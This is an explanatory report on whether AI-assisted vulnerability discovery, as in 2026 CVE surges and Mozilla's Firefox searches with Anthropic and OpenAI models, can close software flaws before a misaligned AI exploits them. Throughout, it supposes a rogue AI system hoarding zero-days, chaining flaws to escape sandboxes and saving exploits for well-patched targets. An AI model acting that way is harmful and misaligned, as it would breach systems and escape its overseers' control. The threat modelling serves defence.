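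More machines could find the same bugs much faster. One machine needed nearly six hours to crash a certain set of programs, while 512 machines would have needed less than a minute. But each additional new bug required multiplying the number of machines, so a steady rise in discoveries took exponential growth in computing power. Böhme and Falk illustrate this with Google, which ran its fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. In their hypothetical example, those machines stop finding bugs, and Google rents a hundred times as many and finds five more critical ones. After Google fixes them, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, to find at most five more.

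Their explanation is that a few bugs are very easy to hit and a great many are extremely hard to hit. They point out that the law fails if all bugs are equally likely to turn up, which the simple model assumes.

Speeding up discovery can help much less when some flaws are far harder to find than others. Suppose there are 500 flaws in five groups of 100, and the discovery rates per flaw in the five groups are 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 a year. If no new flaws appear, a year of searching at normal speed finds about 74 flaws, a tenfold faster search finds 174, and a hundredfold faster search finds 274, so each tenfold increase adds another 100. If all 500 flaws had a rate of 0.1, the tenfold search would find 316 and the hundredfold search practically all of them.

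New flaws widen the gap between the easy and hard groups. If ten join each group every year, searching ten times as fast keeps the two easiest groups small. But the two hardest groups keep growing, because the search finds only about one flaw a year in the second-hardest group and one every ten years in the hardest.

How much this matters depends on the next attacker's speed and tools. Suppose defenders search for a year at tenfold speed and fix everything they find, again with no new flaws. An attacker who then searches for a year with the same tools at the same speed finds 33 flaws, compared with 174 if the defenders had done nothing. That is a large reduction, even though two thirds of the original flaws remain. If the attacker is ten times as fast as the defenders were, it finds 104. An attacker with a different kind of tool may also have little trouble finding the "hard" flaws.

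Several security researchers who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk said that the way to find new bugs is to build a better fuzzer. One noted that a fuzzer that understands the format of a program's input can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power. The exponential law applies to scaling up the same method. An AI that reads source code uses a different method, so the law doesn't show that AI discovery must slow down in the same way.

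### Faster or more creative?

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, separate the speed of a search from its ability to keep finding new things. They describe the rate of discovery after $t$ weeks as

$$R = Ct^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $C$ sets the initial rate of discovery, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that rate falls. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the total number of discoveries approaches a limit, but if it is below 1, the total keeps growing, at least until the software has no flaws left.

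Lohn and Jackson took their values of $\alpha$ from earlier experiments. It was between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzing and about 0.4 for bug bounty hunters as a group. They estimate that one fuzzing campaign found about 36 distinct bugs in 18 days, and by their formula it would have found only about six more if it had run forever. By the same formula, the bounty hunters would find about 97 flaws in the first year and over 400 in ten years.

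Böhme and Falk's law puts $\alpha$ at 1, exactly on the threshold. If each doubling of the search time yields the same number of new bugs, the discovery rate falls as $1/t$ and the total found grows with the logarithm of time. Their fuzzers used feedback from the program to choose the next inputs, unlike the simple fuzzers that produced the values of 2 to 4, which may be why they kept finding bugs for longer.

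In a plain-language brief of the same name, Lohn and Jackson conclude that tools that only speed up the search for flaws help defenders, because a software maker can use them before release to find most of the flaws they can detect. They worry about more creative tools, which keep finding new flaws after the software is in use and "may actually hurt more than they help." They recommend that research focus on speed rather than creativity.

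The worry about creative tools makes sense if fixing is slow and attackers learn of each flaw, but avoiding those tools seems like a mistake when the threat is misaligned AI. The flaws exist whether or not defenders find them, and a capable rogue system would presumably be creative too. If defenders use only fast, unimaginative tools, they will fix the flaws that any tool could find and leave the rest for the rogue system. Holding back would make more sense if it could prevent creative tools from being built, but AI developers have strong commercial reasons to build systems that understand code well.

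Lohn and Jackson are more convincing on what to speed up after a flaw is public. They modelled the race between patches and attack code for vulnerabilities that became public before a patch existed. In their model, the share of machines open to a working attack peaked at 41% after 55 days. Getting people to install patches five times as fast helped much more than writing the patches instantly, which barely changed the peak. So in the worked example, a company that uses AI to write 1,000 patches a year may still have a fixing capacity of 100.

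### When attackers have the same tools

Attackers can use AI to search as well, and it isn't obvious who gains more when both sides speed up. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. In their model a system has $N$ vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in enough effort to find $A$ of them and the defender enough to find $D$, and each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. An attacker can use only the vulnerabilities that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days it ends up with is

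$$\min(N,A) \times \frac{N - \min(N,D)}{N}.$$

Suppose $N = 10$ and both sides make the same effort. If each finds one vulnerability, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets 0.9 zero-days on average. If each finds five, the attacker gets 2.5. If each finds nine, the average falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides therefore gives the attacker more zero-days until each side has found half the vulnerabilities, and fewer after that, because the defender has also found most of what the attacker finds.

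*Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a 2026 forum post, describes the change as a move from sparse to dense sampling. It guesses that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. If attackers and defenders had each found 75%, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula would leave attackers with about 19% of all the vulnerabilities, down only modestly from the peak of 25%. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, from the security company AISLE, is more pessimistic. It grants that the number of bugs is finite but argues that each better model exposes a new set that earlier tools couldn't reach, and that we are nowhere near running out. If that is right, 75% of what today's tools can find might be a small part of the total.

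The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic for defenders. Copies of the same AI model will tend to notice the same mistakes in a program, whereas two people may notice different ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that such overlap favours the defender. With complete overlap and equal effort, the attacker would have no zero-days. The overlap would be smaller if a rogue system were built on a different model or deliberately looked where the defenders hadn't.

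Garfinkel and Dafoe also leave out new vulnerabilities, and they say defenders win in the long run only if they find most of the flaws and outpace the arrival of new ones. The company from the earlier example can show what happens in between. Go back to 500 hidden flaws, 50 new ones a year and instant fixes, with all flaws equally easy to find. An attacker with the same tenfold tools starts searching from nothing, independently of the defenders. If $V$ is the number of flaws that the attacker knows about and the defenders don't, then

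$$\frac{dV}{dt} = kr(U - V) - krV.$$

The first term counts the attacker's new discoveries, and the second counts the flaws it loses when the defenders find and fix them. If both sides start on the same day, the attacker's collection peaks at about 132 flaws after nine months. If the defenders have a year's head start, it peaks at 61, and with three years it peaks at 28. In every case it ends up at 25, because new flaws keep arriving and the attacker finds half of them first.

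Christiano's argument depends on this kind of benefit, and most of it comes in the first year or two. Even so, 25 flaws are plenty for a rogue system that needs only one way in. Most of the benefit is lost if flaws are fixed slowly rather than instantly. If only 100 can be fixed a year, an attacker arriving after one year faces 450 unfixed flaws instead of 216, and one arriving after three years faces 350 instead of 72.

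Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a related result with a more detailed queue. In their model, a flaw lasts until defenders discover it, plus the time it waits in the queue and the time it takes to patch. Flaws arrive irregularly, so a queue forms even when the team has capacity to spare. They prove that, for a fixed total of discovery speed and patching speed, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws are introduced, so putting everything into the faster of the two is wasteful.

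In the worked example, fixing flaws is the bottleneck for the first nine years. After that, the bottleneck is finding them, because a new flaw stays hidden for a year on average, while the team could clear it from the queue in about a week. Spending on better search then helps more than spending on faster fixes.

Cosandal and colleagues also model the number of attackers targeting each flaw as growing over time. In one example, that number grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and clear them from the queue at 0.20. Both defensive rates exceed the attackers' growth rate, and a flaw suffers 34 attacks on average before defenders patch it. When AI doubles the abilities of both sides, discovery rises to 0.50 and clearing to 1.20, but the number of attackers grows at 0.55, faster than discovery. The average number of attacks becomes infinite because the few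 flaws that stay hidden for a very long time attract enormous numbers of attackers.

The infinite average shouldn't be taken literally, since the world has a limited number of attackers. The result also depends on the model's assumption that AI speeds up the rate at which attackers join but not the rate at which they leave, which is why a twofold improvement makes their number grow almost four times as fast. In a version where interest in a flaw fades with time, the average stays finite. Still, the example shows that equal improvements on both sides can leave defenders worse off, even if they began ahead.

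All of these models assume that the defender can do some searching and some fixing. Murphy and Stone object that many organisations can do very little of either. They run old software, leave security posts unfilled and put off updates, often because no attacker has found them worth the trouble so far. If $D$ is zero in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the attacker keeps everything it finds, and it finds more with each improvement in its tools. More searching never starts to favour such an organisation unless somebody else does the searching and gets the patches onto its machines.

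## What has happened to vulnerability counts since AI began finding flaws?

By mid-November 2026, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities had gained about twice as many entries as in all of 2025, and AI found many of the extra flaws. This supports Christiano's argument only if fewer flaws remain hidden. The evidence on that is much weaker, and researchers already disagreed about it before AI began finding flaws.

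### Did searching use up flaws before AI?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), computer security researcher Eric Rescorla asked whether finding and patching flaws makes software measurably safer. If searchers are using up a program's flaws, they should find fewer each year. Rescorla looked for this decline in published vulnerability records for several operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. Publishing a flaw puts users at risk because it tells attackers about the flaw, and many users patch late. If removing one flaw hardly reduces the number left for attackers to find, it is unclear what users gain in return for that risk.

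Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter got a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code, over a period of seven and a half years. They traced each vulnerability to the version that introduced it. About 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already in the code when the study period began, and reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time. The decline was slow, since finding half of them took at least 2.6 years.

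The two results are compatible. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate, but he did not show that the rate was constant, and a decline as slow as OpenBSD's is easy to miss in a few years of noisy data. Ozment and Schechter also had better data because they worked from the history of the source code, while public databases often list only roughly which versions a flaw affects. OpenBSD was also unusual because a small team reviewed the same code repeatedly.

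Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. Reports about old OpenBSD code might have fallen because researchers lost interest in it. The number of remaining flaws could also have been shrinking while the rate of reports stayed constant, if more people joined the search every year. AI makes this problem far worse because the amount of searching has changed so much.

### The totals for 2026

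*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the counting site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 CVEs for 2026 on the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, had counted 100,222 by the previous afternoon. If the autumn's pace continues, the 2026 total will be about 120,000.

The forecasters did not expect this. FIRST, an international forum of security incident-response teams, predicted 59,427 CVEs for the year, as Quinn (2026), in *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers*, reported, though it also told security teams to prepare for more extreme outcomes. In June, Gamblin and Leverett (2026), in *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update*, raised FIRST's figure to about 66,000. The total passed that in the middle of September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just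 the Beginning* (2026), which takes its counts from the official US database. The monthly projections in Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, were already too low by July:

| Month in 2026 | Revised forecast | Published |
|---|---|---|
| July | 5,761 | 10,477 |
| August | 5,499 | 10,740 |
| September | 5,736 | 15,074 |
| October | 5,784 | 13,932 by the 25th |

The July and August counts are Google's, and the later ones are DefectDojo's. The two sources don't match exactly, since DefectDojo's other figures imply about 12,700 for August. But the forecast was wrong whichever database is used. September's total was more than three times that of September 2025.

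How far the forecast missed depends on which baseline is used. Gamblin and Leverett wrote in June that the year was running 46% above the original forecast, but they seem to have used a baseline of 43,757 CVEs, which appears in Gamblin's table, instead of the 59,427 that FIRST had published. By mid-November, the total was 64% above the published figure.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, quoted by Cornelißen, attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. Large software makers' records fit this. *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that Oracle had fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in one update, compared with 309 in the same update a year earlier. A recent Chrome update fixed 433, compared with 11. Google's staff had reported 401 of those 433, so the company that could fix the flaws had usually found them itself. Christiano's argument depends on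 this, and the Chrome figures support it at least for a company as rich as Google.

In early November, *AI Vulnerability Finding*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quoted a social media comment claiming that people had found 3% of all "critical" bugs in recorded history in the last month. The comment also claimed that the year was on pace to add about 100,000 bugs, or about 26%, to the all-time total. The 100,000 figure is sound and even a little low, since the official database already had 88,770 for the year on 25 October. The 26% looks too small. The catalogue held only a little over 300,000 entries at the end of 2025, so 100,000 more would add nearly a third.

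The 3% is less alarming given that October's new entries of all kinds came to about 4% of the all-time total. If the comment is right, the number of critical flaws was growing more slowly than the total. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) similarly reports that the critical share of CVEs has roughly halved as the total has grown. One of Schneier's readers objected to the gloomy tone, arguing that the bugs were probably there all along and that people were now fixing them faster than ever.

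### More flaws in every Linux release

Vulnerability counts have surged in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a graph from the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which versions 6.9 to 6.19 averaged around 500 CVEs each. The number rose to about 1,000 per release starting with version 7.0, passed 1,500 with 7.2, and could exceed 2,000 with 7.3. AI tools caught most of the bugs in the recent releases.

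Most of these flaws are minor or affect obsolete drivers and features that few people use. The kernel team also assigns CVE numbers unusually freely. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (Jericho, 2026) explains that the team knows some of its entries aren't real vulnerabilities but assigns them because "any bug could be a security bug". An AI that helps fix a thousand ordinary bugs can therefore add hundreds of CVEs while closing few ways to break into a computer.

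The count understates the progress in one respect, because deleting code removes its undiscovered flaws along with the known ones. Earlier in the year the maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an old kind of digital telephone line, which had contained dozens of CVEs. If maintainers respond to AI reports by deleting code that nobody needs, the total number of flaws falls by more than the number reported.

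The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code, and TechSpot expects thousands more vulnerabilities in it. The counts so far show no sign that undiscovered vulnerabilities are running low.

### Why the totals don't show how many flaws are left

A CVE total depends on how many flaws exist, how hard people search for them, and what they report. Discoveries could double because people searched twice as hard through the same number of flaws, or four times as hard through half as many. In the previous section's model, discoveries jump at first because a faster search is shrinking the stock of flaws.

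Changes in reporting can shift the total substantially even when the software hasn't changed. In November 2025, the number of CVEs published was 25% lower than a year earlier. Gooding, in *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*, attributes the drop to slowdowns at a few large publishers of CVEs. One of them, Patchstack, had slowed down because it was moving its internal systems.

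Part of the 2026 rise in vulnerability counts comes from old flaws that some people had known about for years. Gamblin and Leverett report that GitHub's security advisories were up 449% on the year before, because GitHub had enlarged its team and was recording old flaws that had never received a CVE number. VulnCheck's output of CVEs rose by 3,119% as it took on cases left over from other organisations. Other entries come from open-source projects that are getting serious attention for the first time. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) concludes that the rise partly reflects better visibility and wider coverage, and isn't simply a decline in software quality.

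Many real discoveries never reach the CVE catalogue. Markovic (2026) notes in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that cloud companies often repair flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE. Other discoveries are added late. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its Claude models in Project Glasswing, but Garrity (2026) could match only 126 of them to published CVEs in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. By 9 November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs, still under 2% of the reported findings and about 0.5% of the year's CVEs. Some of the other findings may be duplicates or mistakes, and some are presumably real flaws waiting for a fix.

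Even so, the totals are good evidence that AI has sped up discovery, because changes in how flaws are recorded can't explain why Chrome's own engineers fixed 433 instead of 11.

### Do attackers want the flaws that AI finds?

Doubling the catalogue would hardly matter to a misaligned system if AI found only trivial bugs. An often repeated figure on this comes from Garrity's report, which identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help and checked them against VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers have used. Fourteen of them (1.3%) were on the list, close to the 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general in the first half of 2026.

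With only fourteen cases, the underlying rate could easily be 0.7% or 2.2%. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the 1.4% comes from dividing all the flaws added to the attack list in six months, including old ones, by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. The AI-found flaws were mostly new, so attackers had had little time to use them. Among flaws of the same age, the AI-found ones may well have attracted more attacks than the others. Garrity's conclusion that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited is therefore stronger than the data support.

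Google's researchers found a clearer difference in severity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) appeared on 30 September and covers vulnerabilities published from January 2025 to August 2026. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that half of the flaws the group identified as likely AI discoveries allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine over a network, as in the hospital example.

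Google's risk ratings show a similar gap. The company rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium risk and 39% low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the rest. About 3% of each group received a higher rating, so by this measure AI had not become especially good at finding the most serious flaws.

Google thinks the difference arises largely because researchers point their AI tools at important infrastructure and at the boundaries that keep ordinary users out of privileged parts of a system, where any flaw is likely to be serious. A person who searched only those places would find serious flaws too. Google also warns that its AI group is incomplete because the catalogue has no standard label for AI discoveries. The reason for the difference hardly matters for Christiano's argument, because defenders are using AI to find flaws in some of the places where a rogue system would also look.

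An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust software that lets staff control computers remotely. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more within a week. The attackers stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Google treats such cases as an early indicator and not yet an established trend.

Attacks in general have also increased. In July, Claims Journal reported that the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities showed no rise, but by 27 November the government had added 324 flaws in 2026, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). VulnCheck's broader list shows a larger change, with 495 flaws added in the first half of the year and 1,363 by mid-November. If the two counts use the same method, the monthly rate more than doubled after June, from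 about 80 to about 190. The share of flaws that attackers used stayed near 1.4%, but the total number of flaws had doubled, so the number attackers used roughly doubled too.

### Would anyone notice if flaws were running out?

The most direct test would be to search the same code repeatedly with the same effort. Suppose a company gives the same AI model the same budget every three months, fixes every flaw the model finds, and leaves new code out of the count. If the model finds 100 flaws, then 60, then 35, the flaws it can find are running out. The company would still need to try a different tool, because the remaining flaws may be ones this model can't find.

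Public data fall far short of this standard. The best-known case is curl, a small, heavily tested program that transfers data for an enormous number of devices. DefectDojo reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, has said each new round of AI scanning turns up new bugs. But according to AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026), only one of the five vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model initially reported as confirmed was real. When a strong model finds only one real flaw in a program that people have examined so often, it could mean that few were left or that the model searched badly that time. The rounds used different tools and amounts of effort, so they can't show a trend in either direction. In Chrome and the Linux kernel, the number of flaws found was still rising at the last count.

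A shortage might also show up as fewer zero-days in attacks, since unfixed flaws would be harder to get. Google's count rose instead, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to eleven a month in the first eight months of 2026. Most of the increase comes from August, which had 22, but the average without August is still a little over nine, so there is no decline.

VulnCheck's data are slightly more hopeful for the first half of the year. Garrity reports that attackers had used 28.93% of 2025's exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 23.43% in the first half of 2026. The number of flaws attacked this early also fell, so the smaller share doesn't just reflect more attacks on published flaws. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list in 2025, so the percentages work out at about 128 early attacks per half-year in 2025 and 116 in the first half of 2026. This 9% drop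 is small enough to be chance, and the data end before Google's bad August.

Even a large drop in zero-day use would have more than one explanation. Attackers don't need a zero-day to break into machines whose owners haven't installed the latest patches. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch and build an attack from what changed. These attacks account for most of the growth Google observed. If such attacks become easy enough, criminals will use fewer zero-days regardless of how many remain. A rogue system might do the same and save its zero-days for targets that patch quickly.

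The third possible sign is price, because sellers should be able to charge more if flaws become scarce. Brokers buy zero-days, often with working attack code, and resell them, mainly to governments. The broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for attacks on phones in 2019, and between $5 million and $7 million for attacks on iPhones in 2024. But offers rose before AI was finding flaws in large numbers, and phone makers had spent those years making their products harder to break into. The rise is evidence that determined companies can make particular products expensive to attack, but it can't show how AI affected the supply of flaws in 2026.

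Price is also a less reliable measure of scarcity than it appears. Buyers pay for the time a flaw stays secret, so a successful search by defenders could make zero-days cheaper while making them scarcer. Suppose a spy agency values access to a certain phone at $100,000 a month. It would pay up to $2 million for a flaw it expects to last 20 months. If defenders start using AI and the agency expects them to find the flaw after four months, it will pay at most $400,000.

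## Does a stronger model still find flaws after a weaker one has searched?

Christiano's argument depends on weaker AI systems finding most of the flaws that a stronger one would exploit. The web browser Firefox is the best public test so far, because several increasingly capable models have searched it in turn. It is also a hard target, because Mozilla, which makes it, has run fuzzers on it for years and pays outsiders who report flaws.

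### From 22 flaws to 271

In early 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in Firefox and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, including 22 security flaws. Anthropic then gave Mozilla an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it was keeping from the general public. In April, Mozilla reported in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 148 had included fixes for the 22 flaws and that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 more, which Mythos had found.

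The stronger model found flaws that the weaker one had missed, and most were serious. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing can trigger them. Another 80 require unusual steps from the victim, and 11 are minor. The flaws Mozilla made public include one that had been in the browser for 15 years and another that had been there for 20.

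A single flaw may not be enough to take over the browser, even if it has a high rating. Firefox runs each website in a *sandbox*, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another that escapes the sandbox. Layers like this make it more valuable for defenders to find even some of the flaws. If a rogue system has a 50% chance of finding each of the two flaws, independently, it gets through 25% of the time. If defenders cut each chance to 20%, it gets through 4% of the time.

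Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 on its code, but they reported too many flaws that didn't exist. The newer method requires the model to demonstrate each flaw. A program called a harness gives the model a file and a prompt that says the file contains a bug. The model then writes and runs a test meant to trigger the bug, and drops the suspected bug if the test fails to trigger it. Mozilla runs many of these searches at once on separate virtual machines, then removes duplicates and passes the rest to its engineers. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

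Mozilla's posts give no false-positive rate for this method. In the comments on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a reader pointed out that 271 real flaws would be less impressive if Mozilla had to pick them out of 27,100 claims. A ratio that bad seems unlikely when each claim needs a working test. The earlier Opus figures also suggest a low false-positive rate. If each of the 112 reports described one bug, about nine in ten were real, although only a fifth were security flaws.

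Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total includes the 271 bugs from Mythos, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 more that Mozilla found itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other models, and a third from methods such as fuzzing. Mythos therefore found roughly 310 of the 423.

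### Was the weaker model unable to find them?

The two searches were too different for the step from 22 to 271 to show a twelvefold difference in ability. The 22 came from Anthropic's two weeks of reports, while Mythos ran on many machines at once, inside a harness that Mozilla's engineers had built and tuned in the meantime. Opus 4.6 could also find more than those 22. Mozilla first tried its harness with that model, looking only for sandbox escapes, and found what it calls "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla offered no baseline from running Opus 4.6 in the same setup as Mythos, as another LWN reader complained. Someone replied, fairly, that the developers were fixing a browser and not writing an academic paper.

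The extra flaws have two possible explanations, with different implications for Christiano's argument. Opus 4.6 might have found most of them with more computer time. In that case, early systems can find what later ones would exploit, and closing the opportunities depends largely on running those early systems for long enough. Or Opus 4.6 might have missed the flaws however long it ran, in which case they stay open until a stronger model arrives, and whoever controls that model gets to them first.

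Mozilla's experience gives some support to each. Its engineers say they saw no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so the search didn't require superhuman insight. But a flaw that a person could have found may still go unnoticed for 20 years, and the engineers also say that every upgrade to a better model improved the whole process, from finding possible bugs to building the tests.

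### Are the zero-days numbered?

Mozilla itself was very optimistic, writing that defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all." It argues that attackers have long benefited from flaws that human experts can find but machines can't. An attacker can spend months of expert time on a single flaw, while a defender has to cover the whole program. If machines can find everything that experts can, every flaw takes little effort to find and the attacker loses this advantage.

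Mozilla also doubts that future models will discover kinds of flaw that people can't understand, because developers built Firefox in modules that humans can reason about. But it adds in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code and people stop understanding it, bugs could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

A finite number of bugs can still be very large, though, and developers keep adding new code. In May, Mozilla wrote that it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. The model had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). By then, Mozilla had been searching with frontier models for months.

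Eighty-one is less than half of the 180 high-severity flaws that Mythos had found. The newer model should have been able to find more, so the drop could mean the supply of flaws is shrinking, but only if the two searches were similar in effort. Some of the 81 may also be in code that Mozilla wrote after April.

The number of fixes in each release is another clue. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reported 76 vulnerabilities in a release at the end of September. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported 167 in Firefox 159, released a month later. Mozilla now publishes a main release every two weeks, so the weekly rates below assume that each of these releases covers two weeks.

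| Period or release | Security fixes | Fixes per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20–30 a month | 5–7 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month | 14–16 |
| April 2026 | 423 | 99 |
| Release in late September 2026 | 76 | 38 |
| Firefox 159, late October 2026 | 167 | 84 |

AISLE's argument would predict a fall followed by a rise, as each model works through the flaws it can find until a better one exposes a new set. But the September figure may be too low. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla used to group the memory bugs it found itself under a single CVE, and had begun to list each one separately by mid-October. The April total avoids this problem because it counts bugs. By October, the rate was close to April's again, even though Mozilla had been searching for six months and could fix whatever it found. These figures give no sign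 that the newest models are running out of flaws to find in Firefox, though the number of flaws may be finite.

OpenAI's model probably accounts for only some of the 167 fixes that TecStudio's headline credits to it. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the model found 81 new flaws and showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than people had thought, which makes 111 in total. Other people were finding flaws at the same time. Of the first twenty entries in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), all high severity, nine list Mozilla as the reporter, six list Amy Burnett of OpenAI, and five list five other people.

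### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

When defenders patch the flaws they have found, a rival loses only the ones it had also found. If a rogue system has collected 100 zero-days and the defenders find and patch 10 of them, it still has 90, even if they also patch hundreds of other flaws.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of over 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a typical stockpile within a year. At that rate, the rogue system would still have 94 of its 100 flaws after one year and 84 after three.

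In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other widely used software. They estimated that a second party independently finds 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days. It isn't surprising that these estimates are higher than RAND's. Herr and his co-authors looked for duplicates among reported flaws, which should include more easy-to-find flaws than the secret exploits Ablon and Bogart studied. By either estimate, at least 80% of the rogue system's collection would still be undiscovered by anyone else after a year.

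Both studies come from a time when people did most of the searching, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model the overlap grows as defenders search more thoroughly. The low overlap in 2017 may therefore have meant mostly that everyone together had found only a small part of what was there. If AI made outsiders discover flaws ten times as fast, RAND's 5.7% a year would become

$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^{10} \approx 44\%.$$

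This assumes that all the flaws in the stockpile are equally easy to find, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Overlap can also show how many flaws are left. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. In the same way, if one model finds $n_1$ flaws in a program, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are the same, the total is roughly

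$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The overlap between two models' findings gives an estimate of how many flaws a program has. If each model finds 100 flaws and 20 are the same, the program has about 500, and the models have found 180. If 80 are the same, it has about 125, and they have found 120. Models with similar training may miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

The Firefox results can't provide this estimate, because Mozilla had fixed the 22 flaws Opus 4.6 found before Mythos found its 271. Both models would have to search the same version of Firefox before any of the flaws were fixed. GPT-6 Cyber reassessed 30 known problems, which is weak evidence of some overlap with earlier searches, but the model may have started from Mozilla's list instead of finding them on its own.

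### Weaknesses in well-studied cryptography

Some of Firefox's flaws are only as old as its latest release, but much of the cryptography used on the internet is decades old, and mathematicians have had strong reasons to attack it throughout. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed since the cryptography was designed.

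An earlier sign came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They had also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use, but the December findings were serious enough for both companies to replace their own cryptography years ahead of schedule. Stronger models seem to have found weaknesses that weaker ones missed, but the companies are withholding their methods and exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether an older model had tried and failed.

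The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. On 2 December, the government urged organisations to move faster to *post-quantum* standards, newer methods that use different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took this as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

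This is close to what Christiano had in mind. AI systems found the opportunity, their developers warned the defenders before attackers were known to have it, and the new standards remove it for everyone who switches to them. But someone who recorded encrypted traffic before the switch can still decrypt it later if the old method fails.

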